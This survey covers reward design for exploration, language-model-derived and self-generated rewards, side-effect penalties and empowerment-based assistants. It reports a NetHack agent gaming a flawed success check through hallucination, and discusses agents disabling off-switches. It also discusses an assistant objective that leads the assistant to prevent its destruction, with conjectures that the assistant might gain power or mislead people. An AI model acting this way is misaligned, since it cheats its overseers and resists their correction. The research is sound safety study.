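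Parisi and colleagues also trained agents in one realistic 3D apartment and tested them in seven other scenes. C-BET agents visited more than twice as many places as any of the others, some of which did worse than a random policy. This test measured only coverage, since the agents had no task. They acknowledge that seeking rare changes could slow an agent down, or lead it to dangerous objects, when the task requires something else.

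Agents can also learn to explore from task rewards. *METTA* (2026) trained agents on many robot-arm tasks and tested them on families of tasks they had never seen. Their success rate was up to about 40% higher than that of other methods. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained agents only to maximise task reward. They learned to explore if the same environment came back often enough for early discoveries to be useful later, and if they had enough memory to use those discoveries. Performance dropped sharply when the environment came back less often or the agents had less memory.

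Both results depend on training tasks that resemble the later ones. The same was true of the reward Metoyer found by search, whose new task again involved a key and a locked door.

### Which conditions predict transfer

The evidence is strongest for observations and how an agent represents them. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared rewards in the same grid environments with two kinds of input. When the agents received a code for the contents of each square, a count bonus did best in every environment, including a 16×16 version of the key-and-door room that ordinary PPO struggled to solve. When they received colour images, the equivalent bonus did poorly in most environments. A maximum-entropy method relies less on how the agent represents states, and its performance fell less. Because the environments stayed the same, the cause is clearer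 here than in the comparison between Craftax and the control tasks.

Randomness in the environment is also a well-supported predictor of failure. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested several intrinsic rewards with and without added noise, on handwritten digits, in a 3D maze and in Atari games. The existing rewards did worse with noise, as in Burda and colleagues' television experiment, while a new reward for learning progress did well in both conditions. A designer can check for this problem in advance by looking for random events that the agent could watch or trigger indefinitely.

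There is less evidence about tasks with many dependent steps. Never Give Up did well on Craftax, which was harder than the control tasks. This fits Keller and colleagues' suggestion that agents need a memory of novelty over both short and long periods. But no experiment here varied only how much the steps depend on each other. One could test the effect of this dependence with two versions of Craftax that look the same, one where each achievement requires earlier ones and one where all achievements are independent.

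The way an environment changes may also affect how well a proxy performs. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) trained agents with eleven exploration methods and then altered the environment without warning, for example by changing which key opened the door, making harmless lava deadly or lengthening a walking robot's thighs. Methods that encouraged diverse experience or added randomness adapted most consistently, but the benefit of diversity depended on the change.

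In the grid environments, methods that learned the original task fastest tended to adapt more slowly afterwards. In the robot and pole-balancing tasks, the fast learners also adapted faster. These are correlations among a few methods with settings tuned on the original tasks, so they don't establish why the pattern reversed. But they give a designer reason to test a proxy after a change like the one the agent will face, since a proxy that scores well before the change could adapt slowly after it.

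## Rewards drawn from what a language model already believes

Most people would choose a new key over a new patch of floor, but a count bonus rewards an agent equally for both unless the designer has built in a preference for keys. During pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, large language models learn from huge collections of human text, which contain a lot of information about which objects and events matter. Researchers turn this knowledge into a reward either by asking a language model to judge what another agent experiences or by training the language model itself on how confident or consistent its answers are. In both cases, the prior about useful behaviour comes from pretraining, so gaps or mistakes in what the model learned there carry over to the reward.

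### Asking a model what is interesting

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game often displays a short message about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." Their method has three steps:

1. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compares pairs of messages from recorded games and picks the better one, or neither.
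2. A neural network learns a reward r for each message that reproduces these choices.
3. An agent trains on that reward, either alone or added to the task reward.

The network in the second step assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If Llama 2 chose the opening door over a bump into a wall nine times out of ten, the two rewards would differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Llama 2 doesn't need to pick actions or have information about the game's controls. Klissarov and colleagues also lowered the reward each time a message recurred within an episode, to encourage the agent to look for other events.

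Agents trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The score-trained agents rushed down to levels where the monsters were too dangerous, while the agents trained on the language model's reward fought more, gained experience and lived longer. Some tasks give a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with the language model's reward made progress on these tasks, while agents with only the task reward, or with a distillation bonus added to it, never succeeded.

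The reward still contains some task information. The usual prompt included hints about good play, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Agents did well without these hints, but adding them in a single sentence clearly raised the score. The recorded games also came from agents trained on the score. The prompt in a later method for NetHack, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), also states a preference for agents that maximise the score. Designers can use such hints deliberately. When Klissarov and colleagues asked for agents that maximise their gold, the agents collected 106% more of it than with the hint-free prompt.

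Their most striking failure came in a task that rewards agents for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Agents given both the task reward and the language model's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, although no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But these agents almost never left the first level. They waited for a yellow mold to appear, killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate. If they then met a monster and didn't attack it, the monster could take on the appearance of the oracle, which the game counted as success. Agents with the task reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the language model's reward gave agents the skills they needed to exploit the flawed check. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, agents learned to go down and look for the real oracle, so the prompt's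 exact wording is part of the reward's design.

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, did away with the messages. They used GPT-4, which can take images as input, to compare pairs of images and pick the more interesting one. They distilled these choices into a reward in the same way and combined it with a disagreement reward:

reward = interestingness + β × disagreement

The weight β rises when the agent is somewhere more interesting than usual. The agent therefore goes to the key first, then tries new actions there.

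In one of their tests, which closely resembles the room with the key, the agent must fetch a key in a large room to unlock a smaller room with an exit. During exploration without task reward, agents given the combined reward reached the exit more often than agents rewarded for disagreement alone. Agents rewarded for interestingness alone often picked up the key but didn't explore enough afterwards to find and open the door. In a second task, where the key opened a chest, these agents stayed beside the chest without opening it. Standing there with the key earned the interestingness reward, and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

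Sancaktar and colleagues then reused the world models from this exploration to learn the tasks. In the key room, this took roughly a hundredth of the 20 million steps that PPO needed from scratch. If we include the million earlier steps of recording and exploration, the saving is closer to twentyfold.

A language model can also choose which tasks an agent practises. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave agents in Crafter a pool of 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. The boring tasks were numerical variants, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. Sampling tasks by learning progress alone doesn't favour the interesting tasks over the boring ones, because an agent can improve at both. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do, and multiplied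 the sampling weight of the rest by 0.001. If the agent is improving equally fast at the interesting and boring tasks and not at all at the hard ones, this raises the interesting tasks' share of its practice from 14% to 99.4%.

Agents trained this way did better than agents that practised tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone. But Zhang and colleagues chose which tasks counted as boring, so the experiment partly measures how well GPT-3's judgements match theirs. If an agent's eventual job were one of the boring tasks, such as collecting ten pieces of wood, it would have had almost no practice at it.

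*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that a model writes as code, and compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive before judging whether it is interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) searches for programs for scoring interestingness that lead to the highest long-term task reward, rather than relying on a given judgement of interest. This applies the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues to mathematical discovery.

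### Rewarding confidence and agreement

When the language model is itself the learner, the question takes the place of the state, and the model acts by choosing tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model earns 1 if its final answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. If nobody knows the correct answers, designers can compute a reward from the model's own output instead:

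self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π)

entropy reward = −(average over tokens of H(π))

majority vote = 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0

Here π is the model's probability distribution over the next token, U is the uniform distribution over tokens, and H is the entropy. Suppose there are only four possible tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, self-certainty is 0 bits and the entropy reward is −2 bits. If it gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, self-certainty rises to 0.62 bits and the entropy reward to −1.36 bits. Both rewards rest on the assumption that a confident model tends to be right, while the majority vote relies on repeated answers tending to be right.

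The table shows two invented sets of 16 sampled answers to the question "Which whole number from 0 to 17 differs from −11,213,141 by a multiple of 18?" The correct answer is 13. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A positive result makes the answer more likely, and a negative result makes it less likely.

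| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Samples that answer 13 (correct) | 10 | 5 |
| Samples that answer 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Samples with other answers | 2 | 2 |
| Training signal for 13, majority vote | +0.77 | −1.13 |
| Training signal for 4, majority vote | −1.29 | +0.88 |
| Training signal for 13, checked answer | +0.77 | +1.48 |

A majority vote gives the same signal as a checked answer when the majority is right, but training pushes the model away from the correct answer when the majority is wrong. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the majority answered 4 and the samples that answered 13 received no reward.

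Researchers have tried to recover correct answers that lose the majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each vote by the model's average confidence over the steps of its reasoning. In one example, eight samples gave five different answers. The most common answer, with three votes, was wrong, and the weighting selected the correct one, which had two. Across four mathematics benchmarks, majority voting raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 47.6 to 58.2, and the weighted method raised it to 62.2. Huang and colleagues instead reward rare answers when the samples disagree and the majority answer when they agree. This gained only 0.4 points over majority voting on one mathematics model. Neither method helps when the model consistently and confidently gives the same wrong answer.

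### Sharpening and collapse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* analyses what happens when training on a majority vote continues. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β set how strongly training penalises changes to the model. If the model fully optimised one round's reward, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the example with the wrong majority develops like this:

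| Probability of answering | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 (wrong) | 56% | 78% | 90% | 96% |
| 13 (correct) | 31% | 16% | 7% | 3% |

A real update moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. The study proves that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. It extends the analysis to confidence rewards and concludes that they all sharpen the model's initial distribution, making likely outputs more likely.

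Sharpening can raise accuracy. If 45% of a model's individual answers are correct, but its majority answer is correct on 60% of problems, sharpening the model until it always gives the majority answer raises its accuracy to 60%.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on checked answers on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty on changes to the model, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

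The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 0.9 per token, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003. Entropy rewards use an average over tokens, and the model learned to lower the average entropy by padding its answers with repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

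The researchers also used a confidence reward to train a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In two cases the answer changed from wrong to right, and in one it changed from right to wrong. When they trained the model on a set of six problems, it learned to answer two other problems correctly, even though the highest-reward answer was wrong for most of the six.

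Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one test with 32 problems, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of them, yet the model still improved on two competition benchmarks. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. The model's KL divergence from its starting point was about half as large after training on 32 problems as after training on 512. Majority voting may therefore be safe for adapting a model to a small set of test problems, as it was in their experiment with 40 such problems.

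### Why more problems can cause collapse

The sharpening theorem doesn't explain the whole decline. If the majority answer to each problem stayed the same, accuracy on the training problems would level off at the share of problems whose majority answer is correct. Accuracy can fall further only if some majority answers change from correct to wrong. In extreme cases, a collapsed model gives the same answer to every problem, which wouldn't happen if training only sharpened the answers to each problem separately.

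Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by the fact that all the problems share one network. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of answering + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem, and λ measures how strongly v does so. Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −. Their effects on v cancel, except for chance differences between samples. If + gets slightly more votes by chance, v moves towards +, which makes + more likely on every problem, so it gets still more votes.

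Meanwhile, each problem is becoming surer of its own answer, and sure problems resist the shared push. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, so this takes longer as N grows. The shared parameter collects the signal from all the problems, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F* / F(a)])

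Here δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, a is the model's initial confidence, F(a) is the speed at which a problem with that confidence sharpens, and F* is the highest such speed. With three samples per problem, sharpening is fastest when the preferred answer has a probability of about 79%. If every problem starts above that, the model doesn't collapse for any N. In simulations that started at 62% with λ = 0.1, the threshold was about 536 problems, and doubling λ cut it to less than a quarter.

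Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Collapse became more common with more problems and with less confident starting models. A version without a shared direction never collapsed, but collapse returned when the direction was added back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. Its best predictions, based on measurements before training, were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Nobody has yet measured λ in a large language model and predicted its threshold.

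Rewarding the Transformer for varying its answers across problems stopped it from giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers now followed another pattern unrelated to the task, so a designer who checks only for identical answers would miss this kind of collapse.

### Which models hold up

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes measuring a model's prior by the number of training steps before collapse. This measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the first step at which the vote-based rewards agree with the correct rewards less than 1% of the time. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also gained more from training on checked answers, and measuring the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

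Different settings shifted the steps but left the ranking of models fairly stable, which supports the claim that the prior matters more than tuning. But seven models and one benchmark are a small sample. The study also describes the measure as needing no correct answers, although the measure's definition compares rewards with the correct ones. A designer without correct answers would need another sign of collapse.

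Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen models with Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and problems about graphs (networks of points and links). Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, while graph problems are rare in most pretraining data. The researchers tried two intrinsic rewards and, for comparison, rewards based on checked answers, some of which were deliberately wrong.

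| Reward | Held up | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers, half of them wrong | Qwen on mathematics and science | Llama on mathematics and science, Qwen on graphs |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and science | The other models, including Qwen2.5-3B on science, which improved and then collapsed after 500 steps |
| Self-certainty | None | All |

Wang and colleagues had more success with Llama, using majority voting to raise the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 18.7 to 26.4. A likely reason is that they trained on the test problems themselves, and their largest benchmark has only 500, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 problems and tested on others.

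To find out why models differed, Rahman and colleagues trained them on eight problems with checked answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's answers were more varied, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. But its reasoning was often unfaithful, meaning that it lacked something needed to justify the final answer or was inconsistent with it, even when the answer was correct. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers, while Qwen was learning methods that it could use on other problems.

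They then tried to fix the base version of Llama-3.2-3B by continuing its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and training it on 43,500 problems with fully written-out reasoning. Its reasoning became more faithful, and reinforcement learning then improved it when the reward came from majority voting, when there were only eight training problems, and when 70% of the labels were wrong. The same extra pretraining followed by training on final solutions alone didn't help in the first two cases. This is strong evidence that the stages before reinforcement learning determine whether a weak reward will work. It is less clear that faithfulness itself is the cause, because the written-out reasoning also taught the model new methods, and another language model judged faithfulness.

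### Gains from random rewards

If pretraining matters that much, even a reward that contains no information might seem to work. In 2025, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo 2, a model with openly published training data, improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

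A coin-toss reward raises the probability of an answer as often as it lowers it, so the gain must have another source. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can't rise above 0.012, but a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems. Others have argued that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models lose less when an update rewards the wrong answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output.

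Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the standard chat format lowers the base model's score, so some of the apparent gain may come from the model adapting to the format.

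Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that contamination can't explain, because the arithmetic problems were newly generated. They trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over 16 runs.

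| Source of the answers | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set, so the difference must come partly from the learner. The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%. They suggest that the prompt brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some random updates happen to strengthen it.

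The average gain is much smaller than the best one. With the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average, but in one run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. A designer needs correct answers to identify that run, so random rewards can't replace them. Random rewards are more useful as a control. If a new proxy reward improves Qwen on MATH-500, a random reward might have done the same, so the comparison should include one.

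### Checking answers outside the model

Sharpening can't take a model far beyond what it already knows, so researchers also look for rewards that depend on more than the model's existing knowledge. Many problems are easier to check than to solve. In a Countdown puzzle, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation.

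*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen models on Countdown puzzles, using the models' judgements of their own solutions as the reward. This worked much better than an entropy reward. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% to over 80% on the puzzles. It did well with both judging prompts tested, while the base model improved with only one.

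The study counts this as an external reward, but the judge was the model being trained, and its accuracy settled somewhere above 50%. A program that does the arithmetic would be fully independent of the model. Other methods run code against tests, check proofs with software, or compare a proposed integral with numerical values. These checks don't weaken as the model changes, but someone has to specify what to check, so the reward again describes part of the task. Wrong code can also pass incomplete tests.

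Predicting unlabelled text needs no such description. The model reads part of a document, writes down some reasoning and predicts what comes next, and the document supplies the answer. One version rewards the model for how much its reasoning helps:

reward = log p(next text | reasoning) − log p(next text | no reasoning)

If reasoning raises the probability of the actual next word from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 1 bit. Unlike majority voting, this reward can correct a model that is confidently wrong, if the text is right. If the text contains an error, the model gets a higher reward for predicting the error than for giving the correct answer.

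## Rewarding an assistant for the options people have

An assistant often doesn't know what the person it works for is trying to do. It can infer the goal from the person's behaviour, but if it guesses wrong, its help can get in the way. A designer can avoid this guess by rewarding the assistant for the person's ability to pursue any goal they might have. This assumes that people are better off with more options. The simplest version protects the assistant's own options and is meant to prevent damage.

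### Penalties for lost options

A task reward rarely mentions everything the agent should leave alone. For example, a robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could do at other tasks. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, and the agent learns a Q-value for each, the best return it could still get after a given action. Then

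penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

The division turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could achieve by waiting, and λ sets how cautious it should be.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1, and as few as five such rewards were enough to discourage side effects in their small gridworlds. They think this works because an agent that is better able to achieve one goal tends to be better able to achieve others.

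Suppose the goal is on the near side of the door, and the shortest route pushes a crate in front of the door, where it gets permanently stuck. Walking around the crate takes two more steps. Pushing the crate confines the agent to 12 of the 24 squares, which lowers what it can expect from a random auxiliary reward by about 4%, as in the comparison of POWER. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, this reduces the agent's reward by about 0.026. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the detour reduces it by less than 0.01, so the agent walks around the crate.

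Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that the designer may want something else done later in the same place. When the task ends, their agent receives

β × Σ F(i) γ^Nᵢ

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal. (It receives the same sum times 1 − γ at each earlier step.) If the next task is equally likely to be any of the 24 squares, blocking the door makes half of the tasks impossible and costs about 0.5β. With γ = 0.99, the detour costs about 0.02, so the agent takes it if β is above roughly 0.04.

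A simpler method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. But some tasks require irreversible actions, and once the agent can't return, this reward no longer discourages further damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette, and after that loses no more reward if it sets the kitchen on fire.

### What to compare with

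Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible gives it a reason to interfere. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent gains by taking it away, because eating it would make every later task that involves the food impossible. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with a baseline, such as an agent that has done nothing since the start. In a deterministic environment, if the agent could reach a goal in n steps and the baseline agent in n′ steps, the task counts for the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The baseline agent can't use the food after the person eats it, so the agent gets no reward for saving it. In their gridworlds, this version avoided both side effects and interference.

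Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. They worried about a robot that earns reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot is penalized for every difference from a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to collect the reward and then throw the vase away. But Krakovna and colleagues found a case where the step-by-step comparison fails. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

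Turner and colleagues also penalise gains in ability, because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that accepts shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would let it disable the switch. Even a penalty on both gains and losses can miss this. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, shutdown would reduce the discounted reward the agent can obtain by 250, but disabling the switch now rather than on the next step changes it by only 1. The version of the penalty that compared outcomes one step ahead failed this test, and the remedy is to compare them several steps later.

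*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the method. The agent has to learn all the auxiliary Q-values, designers have no principled way to choose λ, and the method gives no guarantee on how often the agent will cause harm. The paper's own method accepts any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ during use, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

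### From the agent's options to a person's

*Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-task reward measures the agent's own ability to do later tasks. A robot that keeps the door key to itself can still open the door, so it loses no reward, even though a person in the same room can no longer get out.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant a reward for the person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions can influence what happens:

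reward = general reward + c × empowerment of the person

The general reward covers requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight. In one test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The table compares an assistant rewarded for empowerment with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's moves, over 100 trials each.

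| What the assistant assumes about the goal | Person reached it | Average steps when successful |
|---|---:|---:|
| It is one of two squares (correct) | 100% | 2.6 |
| It is one of two squares (wrong) | 55% | 3.3 |
| It could be any square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Nothing (empowerment) | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring assistants failed when they moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both stayed stuck. The empowering assistant avoided this, but it was slower than an assistant with a short, correct list of goals.

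Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot that could override their controls. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so they used a substitute, the variance of the craft's final position over 10 random simulated continuations. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included this variance as a bonus and in 17% when it didn't. The copilot with the bonus had learned to steady the craft, and players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the game easier. The difference in how much control they felt wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

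The copilot also earned reward for landing at the goal, although it couldn't see where the goal was. The experiment is therefore evidence that empowerment helps when added to a task reward, but not that it can replace one. When Du and colleagues made the weight on empowerment too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

Standard empowerment considers every way the person could choose actions, including ways they never would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's actual choices carry about the future. The assistant earns

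reward = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g)

Here a_R is the assistant's action, a_H is the person's action, and g is a later state. The functions φ, φ′ and ψ produce learned vectors, and their dot products score how well the inputs predict g. The reward is how much knowing the person's action improves the prediction. For example, if pressing a button raised the probability of the eventual outcome from 0.25 to 1, the press carried 2 bits of information about that outcome.

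### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that suggest code. A programmer has little influence on the program when typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

Their method, Empower, needs only finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point and selects how much of the following text the assistant should learn to write:

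i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | program so far) < η

π̂ is the probability that a language model gives to those tokens, and η is a threshold. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. With η = 4, their product must stay above 1/16, or about 0.06. It is 0.13 after four tokens and 0.04 after five, so the assistant learns to write four. With η = 0.32, the limit is 0.80, and it learns to write only the first.

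The rule relies on an upper bound. The next token can't carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability, but it can carry much less. For instance, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

In one study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with Empower (η = 4). The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

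| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so participants may have liked them for being short rather than for where they stopped. Ellis and colleagues report participants' preferences and edits, but not whether they solved the problems more often.

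Simulations provide some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer on 554 problems and solved 17.6% of them with the Empower assistant. It solved 6.4% with the untrained model limited to 10 tokens, although it accepted that model's suggestions almost as often (65% of the time, against 67% for Empower). However, the simulated programmer couldn't delete anything it had accepted, so a bad suggestion did more harm than it would to a person. Gemma also wrote the programs that Empower learned from, and all the problems were competition exercises, so the method's value for everyday programming remains untested.

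### Power across people and time

An assistant's actions can affect many people besides its user. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that covers all of them. The assistant needs a model of how each person would act for each goal they might have, but it forms no beliefs about which goal they actually have. From this model it calculates C, the discounted probability that the person would reach a given goal, and then

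power of one person: I = log₂ Σ C²

power of everyone at one time: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The first sum runs over goals and the second over people. Squaring C favours reliable options. For example, a person who can reach either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit, while one with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Because C depends on what the person would manage to do, an option they can't use adds nothing.

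The parameter ξ sets how much inequality matters. The table shows P for two people with ξ = 1.

| First person | Second person | Total | P |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.00 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.00 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | −0.001 |

Taking away the first person's last bit lowers P even if the second person gains 9 bits, and no larger gain could offset the loss. With ξ = 3, gains to as many as seven others who started with 1 bit each couldn't offset it either.

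A similar formula combines P over time and penalises periods when people have little power, and another penalises uncertainty. The assistant then favours actions that give people high long-term power, but it does not always choose the highest-scoring one, because the measure or the model might be wrong.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these forms from axioms, for example that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise P. The derivation makes the value judgements explicit but doesn't justify them, so someone who rejects that axiom has no reason to accept the formula. The axioms also don't determine ξ.

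For a few toy situations, they prove what an assistant with this objective would tend to do.

- It limits the number of options it offers. If the person chooses imperfectly, with rationality β, the best number is about e^β − 1, which is 6 for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.
- It asks for confirmation. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, asking once before acting raises C from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking twice lowers it slightly.
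- It makes binding commitments about its own behaviour, because a person can plan better when they know what it will do.
- It usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it.

The last result could worry a designer who wants to keep control. In their numerical example, the assistant's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the assistant leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about 1 in 11 steps. Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability to discourage this kind of resistance. Here the assistant resists because it expects people to lose power without it, which may be true or an error in its model.

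Heitzig and Potham conjecture other behaviours without formally analysing them. They expect the assistant to follow social norms, to divide resources fairly evenly, and to withhold the means of self-harm from a person who would probably use them. They also think it might gain more power than the people it helps, or give those people false beliefs about one another if that improved coordination.

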